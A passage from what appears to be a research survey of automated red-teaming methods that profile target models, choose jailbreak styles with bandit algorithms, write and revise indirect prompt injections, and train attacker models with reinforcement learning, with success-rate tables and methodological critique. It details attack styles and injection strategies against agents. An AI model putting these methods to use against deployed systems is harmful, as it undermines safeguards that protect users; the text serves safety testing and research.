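In a case from Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond Jailbreaks*, the profiling agent learned through conversation alone that its target could verify users, check balances, withdraw funds and run database queries. A tester who knows this can check whether the target will withdraw money for someone it hasn't verified, which a stock list of jailbreaks would probably never try. But the list of tools doesn't show whether the target is more likely to yield to an official-looking order or to praise. LoopTrap's profile, by contrast, scores reactions to pressure but doesn't cover what the agent can do.

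### A profile fitted to repeated choices

A third approach borrows from psychology. In *Profiling the Irrational Agent*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks that weaken a model's resistance over many turns. They adapted the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people choose repeatedly between decks of cards and learn from their wins and losses. In their version, a language model receives a harmful instruction and must either refuse or comply on each of 50 turns, with feedback after each choice. They tested 13 models in eight scenarios, which varied the size of the reward, the language of the feedback and the framing.

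They then fitted a learning model to each sequence of choices. The model is an extension of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard account of how animals and people learn from rewards. It assigns a value *Q* to each option and updates the value of the chosen option *a*ₜ after a reward *r*ₜ:

$$Q_{t+1}(a_t)=Q_t(a_t)+\alpha^{\pm}\big(r_t-Q_t(a_t)\big)$$

The learning rate is α⁺ when the outcome is better than expected and α⁻ when it is worse. The probability of each choice then depends on its value and on two further influences:

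$$P(a)\propto\exp\!\Big(\beta\big[Q_t(a)+\theta\,\mathbf{1}_{a=\text{comply}}+\lambda\,\mathbf{1}_{a=a_{t-1}}\big]\Big)$$

Here θ is a built-in leaning towards compliance, λ is the tendency to repeat the last choice, and β is how strongly the model favours the better option. A sixth parameter lets emotive or exaggerated feedback carry extra weight. Together, the six fitted values make up the target's profile.

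In the baseline scenario, the average vulnerability score was 0.00. It rose to 0.76 when the feedback emphasised what the model had missed by refusing, and to 0.65 under a threat. Offering a larger numerical reward raised it only to 0.28. Models also learned about four times as fast from good outcomes as from bad ones, with average learning rates of 0.74 and 0.18. *Profiling the Irrational Agent* reports that scale alone didn't explain which models were vulnerable.

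The version of the learning model with all six parameters fitted the choices best, but it had an advantage from the start because neither of the two measures of fit that Yang and colleagues used penalises extra parameters. The forced choice is a further simplification, as they acknowledge, because a real chatbot can hedge, ask a question or comply in part.

Yang and colleagues' findings are also hard to reconcile with a single fixed profile for each model. The fitted numbers changed with the scenario, and threats, appeals to authority and feedback about missed rewards each shifted several of them at once. They treat vulnerability as arising during the interaction, and they use the profiles to diagnose failures, not to choose attacks. Their method also requires far more testing than LoopTrap's eight runs, with 24 sequences of 50 turns, or 1,200 choices, for each harmful instruction.

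## Choosing an attack style from the target's responses

A tester can start attacking before the target's profile is finished. Each attempt gives evidence about which attack styles work on the target, and a system can use that evidence to choose the next style. But if the number of attempts is limited, trying a style that may not work leaves fewer attempts for one that already does.

Statisticians call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. Each option is an arm. The gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between exploration (trying machines to learn their rates) and exploitation (playing the machine with the best record so far). The usual measure of failure is cumulative regret, the total reward lost compared with playing the best arm every time.

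The ε-greedy rule picks the arm with the best record most of the time and a random arm with a small probability ε. The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule instead gives every arm *k* a score and picks the highest:

$$U_k=\hat{\mu}_k+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_k}}$$

Here μ̂ₖ is the arm's average reward so far, *n*ₖ is the number of times the system has tried it, *N* is the total number of attempts across all arms, and *c* sets how strongly the rule favours exploration. The second term is an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as the system tries an arm more often.

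Suppose option A has succeeded 6 times in 10 and option B once in 2. With ε = 0.1, the ε-greedy rule chooses A 95% of the time. With *c* = √2, UCB gives A a score of 0.6 + 0.70 = 1.30 and B a score of 0.5 + 1.58 = 2.08. UCB tries B next because two attempts are too few to rule it out. B would have to fail three more times in a row before UCB returned to A.

### Red-Bandit

*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, October 2025) applies both rules to jailbreaks. Its arms are ten versions of one attacker model, Mistral-7B, each with a small set of add-on weights trained for a single style. The styles are slang, technical terms, role play, authority manipulation, misspellings, word play, emotional manipulation, hypotheticals, historical scenarios and uncommon dialects. Training rewarded each attacker when the safety classifier Llama Guard marked its prompt as unsafe. It did not use the target's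 responses, so the ten attackers are the same for every target.

All the adaptation happens at test time. The bandit picks a style, the matching attacker writes a prompt for the harmful goal, and the target replies. A smaller version of Llama Guard then classifies the reply, and the style gets a reward of 1 if the classifier labels it unsafe.

Ziakas and colleagues tested the system on 104 instructions from AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests. The strongest competing system was Atoxia, an earlier attacker that was also trained with reinforcement learning but doesn't adapt during the test.

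| Target | Atoxia, ASR@1 | ε-greedy, ASR@1 | UCB, ASR@1 | Atoxia, ASR@10 | ε-greedy, ASR@10 | UCB, ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.1% | 61.5% | 70.2% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | 82.7% | 71.2% | 63.5% | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 18.3% | 39.4% | 33.7% | 41.4% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 61.4% | 35.6% | 30.8% | 92.7% | 97.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.6% | 31.2% | 24.0% | 88.3% | 94.2% | 92.2% |
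| GPT-4o | 48.2% | 36.6% | 29.8% | 82.4% | 85.6% | 93.3% |

With one attempt per instruction, Atoxia did better on every target except Llama 2. With ten, both versions of Red-Bandit did better on all six. Ziakas and colleagues attribute this reversal to exploration, which they say leads to fewer successes early and more later. But ten attempts in varied styles might beat ten similar ones even if the styles were picked at random, and they report no ASR@10 figure for random choice. They also took Atoxia's figures from its own paper instead of rerunning it.

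On HarmBench, Red-Bandit had up to 20 attempts per behaviour. Its UCB version succeeded on 85.0% of behaviours against Llama 2 7B, compared with 20.0% for the best earlier method, and on 70.5% against Qwen 7B, compared with 73.3% for the white-box method GCG. PAIR and TAP scored lower than UCB on all six models, but they use their queries to search for a single test case per behaviour, while Red-Bandit succeeds if any of its 20 prompts works.

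The AdvBench scores depend on a crude judge, which counts a reply as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. In *TRAP*, Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh (2026) compared nine automated judges with the majority vote of three people. A keyword rule like this one marked 79.2% of replies as jailbreaks, against 45.8% for the people, and was the least accurate of the eight judges they scored. Ziakas and colleagues rejected GPT-4o as a judge because it often labelled successful attacks safe. In the one example they print, however, the reply is generic advice on how to research car theft and its prevention, and GPT-4o's verdict looks correct. The HarmBench results are more trustworthy in this respect because they come from a trained classifier that agreed well with people in the *TRAP* comparison.

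The targets also all date from 2023 or 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how Red-Bandit would do against current models.

To separate the bandit from the training, Ziakas and colleagues removed each in turn, with Llama-3.1-8B as the target and one attempt per instruction:

| Attacker | Random style | Style chosen by ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Without style training | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| With style training | 55.8% | 58.7% |

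The bandit added 12.4 points to the untrained attacker but only 2.9 to the trained one. On 104 instructions, the smaller gain is 61 successes instead of 58, which could easily be chance. Training may have made all ten styles good enough that the choice among them mattered little. The ablation is therefore stronger evidence that training helps than that adapting to each target does.

### Selection counts as a diagnosis

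Ziakas and colleagues also present Red-Bandit as a diagnostic tool. They argue that the styles the bandit selects most often reveal the target's particular weaknesses. If so, the two rules should select similar styles on the same model, but they agreed on only one model in four.

| Target | Most frequent style under UCB | Most frequent style under ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hypotheticals, 17.2% | Hypotheticals, 75.7% |
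| GPT-3.5-turbo | Historical scenarios, 34.7% | Uncommon dialects, 71.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Historical scenarios, 22.7% | Uncommon dialects, 45.6% |
| GPT-4o | Historical scenarios, 23.7% | Slang, 45.8% |

On GPT-4o, slang was the top choice under ε-greedy but tied for last under UCB. The written diagnosis also follows a different rule for each model. It describes GPT-4o as most affected by historical scenarios and role play, the top choices under UCB, and GPT-3.5-turbo as vulnerable to uncommon dialects and hypotheticals, the top choices under ε-greedy.

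How often the system selects a style depends on its own tendencies as well as the target's behaviour, so selection frequency doesn't measure vulnerability. RedAgent's counts of successful strategies have the same problem. If several styles work about equally well, ε-greedy can keep choosing whichever succeeded first and seldom test the rest. It chose uncommon dialects for only 0.2% of its attempts on GPT-4o. With 104 instructions and at most ten attempts each, that is at most two attempts, far too few to show that GPT-4o resists the style.

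The frequencies also add up to 100% for every target, so a model that is vulnerable to all ten styles and a model that resists all ten could have the same distribution. A vulnerability profile needs the success rate of each style over a reasonable number of attempts. For their ablation, Ziakas and colleagues ran a version that chose styles uniformly, but they report only its overall success rate.

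Bandit theory treats earning reward and learning about the arms as separate problems. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) judges an algorithm by its simple regret, the expected shortfall of the arm it recommends after it has finished exploring. According to the survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), the simple regret *r*ₙ after *n* rounds has a lower limit that depends on the cumulative regret *R*ₙ:

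$$r_n\ge e^{-C R_n}$$

where *C* is a positive constant. The less reward an algorithm sacrifices along the way, the higher this lower limit on the error of its final recommendation. Finding the best arm therefore calls for a different algorithm, and so does estimating the average of every arm.

Even the success rates in a bandit's log can be biased. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains that an arm with an unlucky start gets dropped and keeps its low estimate, while a lucky one gets more attempts, which pull its estimate back towards the true rate, so the estimates are too low on average. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) adds that stopping when an arm looks good, or picking out the best-looking arm afterwards, biases the estimate upwards, so the net error can go in either direction.

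### LoopTrap's prior

LoopTrap combines a bandit with its profile of the target. Xu and colleagues score each strategy *P*ₖ as

$$U(P_k)=\hat{\mu}(P_k)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_k}}+\lambda\,\pi(P_k)$$

The first two terms are ordinary UCB, with average step amplification as the reward. The last term is a prior, an initial preference from the profile scores. Xu and colleagues set λ to 0.3, and π is at most 1, so the profile can add at most 0.3 to a strategy's score.

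This adjustment is small. GPT-4o scored 0.80 for recursive susceptibility and 0.45 for phase compliance, which gives a pure recursion strategy an advantage of about 0.11 over a phase strategy. The exploration bonus, with *c* = 1.5, is much larger. After 11 attack episodes, it is 2.32 for a strategy that LoopTrap has tried once and 1.64 for one it has tried twice. That difference of 0.68 is about six times the advantage from the profile, which helps explain how LoopTrap recovered from a profile that ranked GPT-4o's weaknesses in the wrong order.

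The formula is also undefined for an untried strategy, because *n*ₖ is zero. Bandit systems usually try every arm once before repeating any. If LoopTrap does the same, the prior mainly determines the order of the first ten trials and, after that, the choice between strategies with similar scores.

LoopTrap also uses the profile outside the formula above. Once it has stored a successful attack that suits the task, it uses the formula only a quarter of the time and otherwise selects from its store, whose scoring rule also includes the profile. The attacker model also receives a summary of the profile when it writes the text. The 4.6-point drop in LoopTrap's success without a profile therefore measures the combined effect of all the profile's uses.

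Exploration seems to matter at least as much. When Xu and colleagues made LoopTrap always choose the strategy with the highest prior, its success rate fell by 6.1 points. The attack settled on one strategy within a few episodes and then found no alternative for tasks where that strategy failed. Successful attacks were almost as strong as before, with step amplification of 3.50× compared with 3.57×.

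### Choosing from larger sets

A bandit helps more when most of its options are poor. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) used bandits to choose among 70 published jailbreaks for 15 open models. The jailbreaks were fixed texts, so the experiment tests the benefit of choosing well among them, separately from any benefit of writing better ones. The bandits trained on about 9,000 harmful requests, trying one jailbreak on each, and then applied what they had learned to 1,239 new requests.

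The best of these bandits used Thompson sampling, which uses the results so far to draw a plausible success rate at random for each arm, then picks the arm with the highest draw. It beat random choice by 37 points on average. Only 16 of the 70 jailbreaks had an average success rate of 60% or more, so random choice wasted many attempts. The best choice also depended on the model. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, Thompson sampling had a 49% success rate, while one of the strongest jailbreaks overall had a 6% success rate.

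Such learning takes many queries. When Shukla and colleagues skipped the practice phase and let the bandits learn on the 1,239 test requests alone, about 18 per jailbreak, success dropped sharply. Bandits that also used the content of each request did worse than those that didn't, and Shukla and colleagues could only guess why.

Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, faced a far larger set. Their system, developed at the bank Capital One, combines one of 50,500 harmful requests with one of 13,311 jailbreak tactics, which gives about 672 million pairs. An earlier system, WildTeaming, draws such combinations at random. Since no bandit could try every pair, theirs learns from similarities between texts:

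1. The system draws 500 random pairs and converts each text into a list of ten numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers.
2. A small neural network with about 2,200 weights predicts each pair's chance of success and its own uncertainty.
3. Thompson sampling picks one pair, and an attacker model writes a jailbreak from it.
4. The target replies, Llama Guard 2 judges the reply, and the network updates its weights.

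The system never reuses a successful pair, so it has to find similar ones. Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 trials per target with a cautious setting that favours exploration and an aggressive one that favours exploitation.

| Target | Random combination | Cautious bandit | Aggressive bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

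The aggressive bandit's successful attacks were more alike than those from random combination, while the cautious bandit's were about as varied.

These gains are large, but they may come largely from learning which harmful topics the target will discuss, rather than from matching tactics to it. The aggressive bandit's 4,500 successes against Llama-3-70B used 2,933 different tactics but only 1,052 different requests. Zymet and colleagues infer that their targets guard against some classes of request more than others, and not necessarily against classes of tactic. A tester with a fixed list of goals can't exploit these differences between requests.

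HarmBench does fix the goal, so the bandit chooses only the tactic. After 10,000 training trials on other requests, and with up to 150 attempts per behaviour, the system succeeded on 100% of behaviours against Mistral-7B and 93.4% against Llama-3-70B. The rates previously reported for AutoDAN-Turbo, an attacker that builds its own library of strategies, were 97.6% and 67.2%. Zymet and colleagues give no result for random tactics with the same 150 attempts, so it is again unknown how much learning contributed.

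Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh's TRAP, which is unrelated to LoopTrap, arranges 164 strategies in a tree. The bandit starts at the root, chooses one of 11 broad families, and continues through narrower groups until it reaches a single strategy. At each branching point, every option *a* has a preference *H*(*a*), which determines its probability:

$$p(a)=\frac{e^{H(a)}}{\sum_b e^{H(b)}}$$

A better-than-average result raises the preference for every choice along the path, and a worse one lowers it. The adjustment shrinks by 15% with each level towards the root. A success with one strategy therefore makes the system more likely to choose related strategies. The system explores at random 10% of the time and keeps its preferences from one harmful goal to the next.

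TRAP had up to ten attempts at each of AdvBench's 520 goals. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh compared it with PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN and FlipAttack:

| Target | TRAP | Best of the four other methods |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97.9% | 25.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.0% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.4% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.2% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.6% | 24.2% |
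| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The other methods ran with their original settings, so the methods didn't all use the same number of queries. TRAP also started with a memory of successful jailbreaks, some of them produced by other attack methods. In a smaller test on 52 goals, a fixed version of this memory raised the success rate against GPT-4o-mini from 23.1% to 61.5%.

The tree itself contributed little. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh tested the bandit with the same 36 strategies arranged as a tree and as a flat list. The tree did better on five of the six models that TRAP could break, by one goal out of 52 on four of them and by four goals on Qwen3-235B. The flat list did better by two goals on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

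The most effective strategies differed between models. Hiding or obscuring the request ranked first of eight strategy families on DeepSeek-V3.2 and last on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh take this as support for adapting to each target, but the ranks come from adaptively chosen attempts, so they have the same biases as any data logged by a bandit algorithm. None of their ablations replaces the learned preferences with random choice, so TRAP's high success rates don't show how much it gained by learning from the target.

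## Writing and revising an attack for one target

After choosing a strategy, such as an appeal to authority, a system must still decide how the attack text should refer to the user's task and fit into the web page or document that carries it. LoopTrap and PIMiner both use a language model to write the text and revise it after failures, but they keep different records of what they learn.

### What LoopTrap's generator receives

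In each episode, LoopTrap uses one strategy on one task and makes up to three attempts. In each attempt, GPT-4o writes three candidate texts, and LoopTrap tries one of them on the target. Xu and colleagues count an attempt as a success if the agent takes at least twice its usual number of steps.

The generator receives four inputs:

- the chosen strategy, with an explanation of how it works
- a written summary of the target's profile, including the strategies that the profile recommends
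- the task, the agent's tools and the expected form of the answer
- notes on any earlier failures in the same episode

Xu and colleagues illustrate the result with a question asking which two Southeast Asian capitals are furthest apart. LoopTrap's text mentioned the capitals and the distances between them, and GPT-4o took 24 steps, four times its usual number. With a static template, it took seven. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of tailoring, because the template had an internal task number where the topic should have been. In a second example, about baseball, the supposedly best static attack on GPT-4o used one of the two strategies that had worked least well on that model in the developers' own study.

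Mistakes in the generator's inputs carry over into the attack text. GPT-4o's short profile wrongly favoured recursion strategies over phase strategies, and that profile stays the same whichever strategy the bandit chooses. A generator writing a phase attack would therefore still receive a recommendation for recursion.

The task description also gives the generator more information than many real attackers would have. Xu and colleagues' threat model assumes that the attacker knows only the type of task, such as coding, yet the generator reads the task itself. A developer testing their own agent has the task description, but someone who plants text on a public web page usually can't know what the next user will ask.

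### Ranking by the model that wrote the candidates

GPT-4o then scores its three candidates by estimating how well each one exploits the weaknesses listed in the profile, how natural it would look in the retrieved material, and how likely it is to keep the agent from recognising that the task is complete. LoopTrap uses the candidate with the highest combined score.

A model may overrate its own work. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of about equal quality. They found that models could be biased for or against their own answers, and that more capable models weren't reliably fairer. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias remains when models score against set criteria, as LoopTrap does. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*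 (2026) attributes part of the reported bias to uncertainty, because a judge that can't answer a question may vote for a wrong answer even when another model wrote it.

Overrating matters less in LoopTrap than this debate suggests, because all three candidates have the same author and LoopTrap needs only their order. Raising every score by the same amount would not change that order. The greater risk is that GPT-4o ranks the candidates by qualities that make no difference to the target. Language-model judges tend to favour longer answers and answers in certain positions, and either bias could affect the ranking of three similar texts. The first criterion also rewards candidates for matching the profile, even when the profile is wrong, and the third requires GPT-4o to predict how a different model will behave.

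A bad ranking wastes one of the three attempts. Xu and colleagues don't report whether the top-ranked candidate does better than one picked at random, so it is unclear whether the ranking helps.

### Revising after a failure

When an attempt fails, GPT-4o reads the failed text, a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and the step amplification. It then notes why the agent probably resisted, how the agent treated the text, and what the next attempt should change. The generator receives this diagnosis before it writes three new candidates. The strategy stays the same throughout the episode, so revision can't correct a poor choice of strategy. If all three attempts fail, GPT-4o reviews them and writes a more general lesson, which the generator receives when the same strategy is used again on a similar task.

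The main danger is a plausible but wrong diagnosis. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined agents that use Reflexion, an earlier method in which an agent writes notes on its failures and rereads them before trying again. Most of their evidence comes from logs of GPT-3.5-turbo doing simulated household tasks. In 16 of the 50 tasks where the agent wrote any notes, at least half of the later notes nearly repeated earlier ones. None of the 121 notes on those 16 tasks mentioned the object the task was about. For example, an agent that had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine wrote 14 notes about a tomato and a microwave.

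Dixit and colleagues then reran the 16 tasks without any notes. The agent solved two on the first try, though it had needed seven and eight tries with notes. It didn't solve the other 14 within ten tries, so bad notes can't have been its only problem. Dixit and colleagues blame feedback that gives only a pass or a fail. When a program extracted the failed actions from the log and gave them to the agent, 86% of the agent's notes named the right object, but it still solved only three of the 16 tasks.

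LoopTrap is less prone to this error because it uses GPT-4o, a stronger model than GPT-3.5-turbo, which receives the agent's actions as well as the outcome. But checking an explanation of why an agent ignored a text is much harder than checking whether a note names the right object.

### How successes become skills

After a success, GPT-4o turns the attack into an entry in a skill library. The entry has seven fields:

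- the strategy
- the kinds of task and agent it suits
- an explanation of why it worked
- an outline of the text with blanks for the details
- the details used this time
- the conditions in which it will probably fail
- the most successful examples

LoopTrap merges two entries if they use the same strategy and their tools and task categories overlap enough. The merged entry keeps the more general description of when to use the attack.

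For a new task, LoopTrap scores each entry as

$$\text{score}=0.30\,\text{sim}+0.30\,\text{perf}+0.10\,\text{explore}+0.30\,\pi(P_k)$$

Here *sim* is the similarity between the new task and the entry's description of suitable tasks, *perf* is the entry's past performance, *explore* is a bonus for entries LoopTrap has seldom used, and π(*P*ₖ) is the strategy's score from the profile. The profile and past performance have equal weight. The profile probably has more influence here than in the bandit's formula, where the exploration bonus overwhelmed it.

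Some of the library's entries may be unreliable. A single successful run is enough to create an entry, and agents vary from run to run, so some entries will record lucky successes. The explanation is GPT-4o's guess, and LoopTrap has no step that tests it. The expected failure conditions are also guesses, because GPT-4o writes them just after a success. Merging can then widen an entry's claims without new evidence. Scoring partly corrects for these problems, since an entry that keeps failing loses its high score. The library seems useful overall, as removing it lowered the success rate by 7.9 points, more than removing any other component.

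### PIMiner's library and router

PIMiner (Wang and colleagues, August 2026) writes indirect injections without a separate profiling stage. Its strategy library starts as a single blank form. Wang and colleagues trained it on 20 cases from each of two benchmarks, with four target models per benchmark, for 160 attacks of up to ten attempts each. Training produced seven strategies in ten files, because three strategies have a separate version for each benchmark.

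A strategy file records which models and tasks the strategy has worked on, how it differs from similar strategies, its general recipe, examples of successes, and known failure conditions. For each new case, a language model called the router reads the examples and the notes on models and tasks, then picks up to three files. If nothing fits, it can pick the blank form, and the attacker model starts from scratch.

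The router's clearest benefit is lower cost, because it shortened the attacker's input by 43% with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker and by 61% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Attack success fell by 1.2 percentage points with Haiku and rose by 7.5 with Sonnet. The test had at most 84 combinations of case and target, so the 1.2-point drop amounts to one combination.

The library starts empty, but the router's instructions already distinguish small target models from frontier ones and mention a kind of text that frontier models tend to filter out.

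The attacker model may follow one of the selected strategies, combine them or try something else. Before each revision, it has to identify a specific cause for the last failure. This is harder in the final test, where it has only a limited view of the target. The feedback it gets there is closer to the pass-or-fail feedback that Dixit and colleagues blame for bad diagnoses.

### Three levels of memory

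The text that PIMiner writes at attempt *j* on case *i* depends on three kinds of memory:

$$p_{i,j}=\text{Attacker}(S_i,\;E_i,\;H_{i,j},\;x_i,\;M)$$

where *x*ᵢ is the case, *M* is the target model, and the other three terms are the memories.

| Memory | What it contains | How long PIMiner keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy library, *S*ᵢ | The files that the router selected | Across benchmarks and target models |
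| Shared notes, *E*ᵢ | Summaries of finished cases, with the last text, the outcome and the attacker's analysis | For one benchmark and one target |
| Case history, *H*ᵢ,ⱼ | Earlier texts, the target's visible output, verdicts and analyses | For one case |

A basic iterative search such as PAIR keeps only the case history, which is why it starts afresh with each new case.

Wang and colleagues compared PIMiner with a version that kept only the case history and dropped the other two memories. On four target models not used in training, those two memories together raised success by 19.8 points with Haiku as the attacker and 17.8 points with Sonnet. Each also helped on its own.

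PIMiner can keep learning about a target during the final test through the shared notes, even though the library no longer changes. It attacks five cases at a time and starts another whenever one finishes. The first five begin with no shared notes, while later cases can use notes from all the cases that have already finished, up to 20,000 characters. A case's result depends partly on its place in the queue, so the cases aren't independent trials.

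### Recording successes and failures

After each training run on one benchmark and one target, a component called the digester updates the library. It sorts the successful attacks by the mechanism that made them work, ignoring differences in wording. If an attack fits an existing strategy, the digester adds it to that strategy's file as another example. If the attack also shows that the strategy works in a wider range of situations, the digester broadens the file's scope and recipe. It creates a new file only when an attack uses a new mechanism.

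The digester also looks for patterns in the failures. When a strategy fails where it was expected to work, according to its file, the digester narrows the stated scope or adds a failure condition, so even a run with no successes can improve the library. Every change must cite an actual case, but deciding which part of a text made it work is still a matter of judgement, as in LoopTrap.

Two of the seven strategies supply about 80% of the examples in the resulting library, which Damianakis and Psounis cite as a case of an attacker returning to what already works. Wang and colleagues treat the number of examples as a sign of each strategy's effectiveness. But the router uses these examples when choosing a strategy, so the counts have the same weakness as a bandit's selection frequencies.

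### Scores in advance and notes afterwards

LoopTrap stores four scores for a target before attacking it, while PIMiner records how well each strategy has worked against particular models. For example, a PIMiner file may list a strategy as confirmed on one model, likely to work on another and not shown to work on a third.

The scores are more useful for a new target because eight short runs produce a complete profile. PIMiner has no verdicts on a model it has never attacked, so the router has to judge by the model's similarity to others until the shared notes build up.

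PIMiner's notes are easier to correct than LoopTrap's scores, because they cite the runs behind them and the digester revises them when new results contradict them. Xu and colleagues describe no step that updates LoopTrap's scores, so a wrong recommendation like the one for GPT-4o would remain in the profile. PIMiner's notes can still understate how well a strategy works, since it may lack a confirmed success on a model only because the router seldom chose it.

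The systems partly overlap, because LoopTrap's skill library also contains notes written from experience. LoopTrap's profile describes the agent's general tendencies, while both libraries describe what happened when a particular kind of attack was used on a particular kind of task.

*ASPIRE*, a system from Google (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), stores a third kind of information, a map of the routes by which outside text could lead an agent to a harmful action, such as from a calendar entry to an email. Each route has a status, such as untested, supported or blocked. ASPIRE first decides which consequence, method and entry point to test, and a separate component then writes the text. After a failure, an evaluator model determines how far the attack got, which is easier to verify than a theory of why the agent resisted. For instance, the agent may have retrieved the text but never called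 the intended tool.

ASPIRE's long-term memory contains lessons about searching, such as when to give up on a route, because He and colleagues think specific attacks often transfer poorly between agents. ASPIRE also writes the innocent user request that triggers each test, so its success rates aren't comparable with those of systems that must use fixed tasks.

### Learning before a single attempt

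All these systems revise their attacks using the target's responses, which is impossible for an attacker who gets only one try. In *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection*, Hou, Hou and colleagues (2026) present SAVOR, a system that learns from training attacks beforehand. It separately analyses what the successful attacks had in common and what caused the others to fail, then groups the findings by the agent's role and the attack's topic. For each group, it writes one set of strategies from the successes, one from the failures and one from both, and keeps whichever works best on validation cases. These strategies then stay fixed, and SAVOR writes one text per test case without seeing any response. It had the highest average success rate in all six combinations of benchmark and target model, although the smallest lead was three successes in 120 runs, and each condition was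 run only once. The held-out test cases involved new attacker tools on one benchmark and new attack goals on the other. On the second benchmark, with one target and one defence, using only successes or only failures lowered the success rate from 81.7% to 66.7%, while always combining them did as well as choosing by validation. On the first benchmark, each further round of reflection changed the outcome of 21% to 25% of the training cases, but gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and the overall success rate stayed between 74.1% and 76.9%.

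## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

SAVOR writes down what it learns from its training attacks, whereas reinforcement learning updates the attacker model's weights. Reinforcement learning produces no profile or strategy library that a person could read, but a trained attacker may write a strong attack on its first try.

### The training loop

Most of these systems use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

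1. The attacker model writes a group of *K* attacks for the same goal.
2. The system inserts each attack into the material the target will read and runs the target.
3. A judge gives each attack a reward *r*ᵢ, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. The algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights so that attacks with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on the attack's advantage:

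$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here r̄ is the group's average reward and σᵣ is its standard deviation. If one attack in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.65 and each failure's is about −0.38. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt would have no successes in roughly 92% of its groups of eight.

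*AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) points out that strong targets give attackers too few rewards to learn from, while attackers trained on weak targets overfit and do poorly against stronger ones.

### Learning from rare successes

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, used an easy target to train an attacker without overfitting to that target. Their attacker, RL-Hammer, is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Training with plain GRPO reached about 60% success against an undefended copy of Llama-3.1-8B but stayed near zero against models with defences. Switching from the undefended model to a defended one during training also failed. But partway through training on the undefended model, the attacker occasionally found strategies that worked on both, so Wen and colleagues trained it on both at once. An attack earns the full reward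 for breaking both models and part of it for breaking only one. They also removed the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, which had kept the attacker too close to its original behaviour.

On InjecAgent, RL-Hammer succeeded in 98% of test cases against GPT-4o, 72% against GPT-5 and 77% against Claude Sonnet 4. The benchmark's own prompts succeeded in at most 3% of cases against each of these models. Wen and colleagues write that RL-Hammer reached at least 80% on every target, but their own results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are below that. On AgentDojo, RL-Hammer succeeded in 51% of cases against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates understate the attack's strength, because the agents completed the attacker's task only 63% and 40% of the time, respectively, even when the user requested it directly.

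Other researchers have since used RL-Hammer to test new defences. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an InjecAgent case in which 20 epochs of training (passes through the training data) produced an attack that broke an undefended Llama-3.1-8B but failed against the defended version. This single case only illustrates how the defence can help.

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, train on the strong target alone and change the algorithm instead. Their first change rewards the attacker for varied output whenever its word choices become too predictable, with a larger bonus when successes are rare. Their second multiplies the advantage of each successful attack by

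$$\gamma(\bar r)=1+(\gamma_{\max}-1)\,\frac{\tau-\bar r}{\tau}$$

whenever the average reward r̄ is below a threshold τ. With γ_max set to 5, for example, a very rare success counts almost five times as much as usual, and the extra weight disappears as successes become common.

Yin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter attacker on 100 question-answering examples, with Meta-SecAlign-8B as the target. They then tested it on 13 benchmarks, 12 of which had supplied no training examples. The average success rates on the first attempt were:

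| Training method | First-attempt success |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 5% |
| PISmith without the variety bonus | 9% |
| RL-Hammer, with the same attacker model and examples | 48% |
| PISmith without the extra weight on successes | 57% |
| PISmith | 87% |

PISmith succeeded within ten attempts in practically every case. Agents were harder to attack. On AgentDojo with GPT-5-nano as the target, an attacker trained only on office tasks succeeded in 24% of cases on the first attempt and 38% within ten. Adding coding-platform tasks from AgentDyn, a harder benchmark built on AgentDojo, to the attacker's training raised these figures to 52% and 75%. The target was the same, so the earlier scores reflected the attacker's narrow training more than GPT-5-nano's resistance.

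AutoInject, from ETH Zürich, gives failed attacks different rewards. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, use GPT-4o-mini to compare each new attack with the best one so far and estimate the probability that the new one is better. The total reward is

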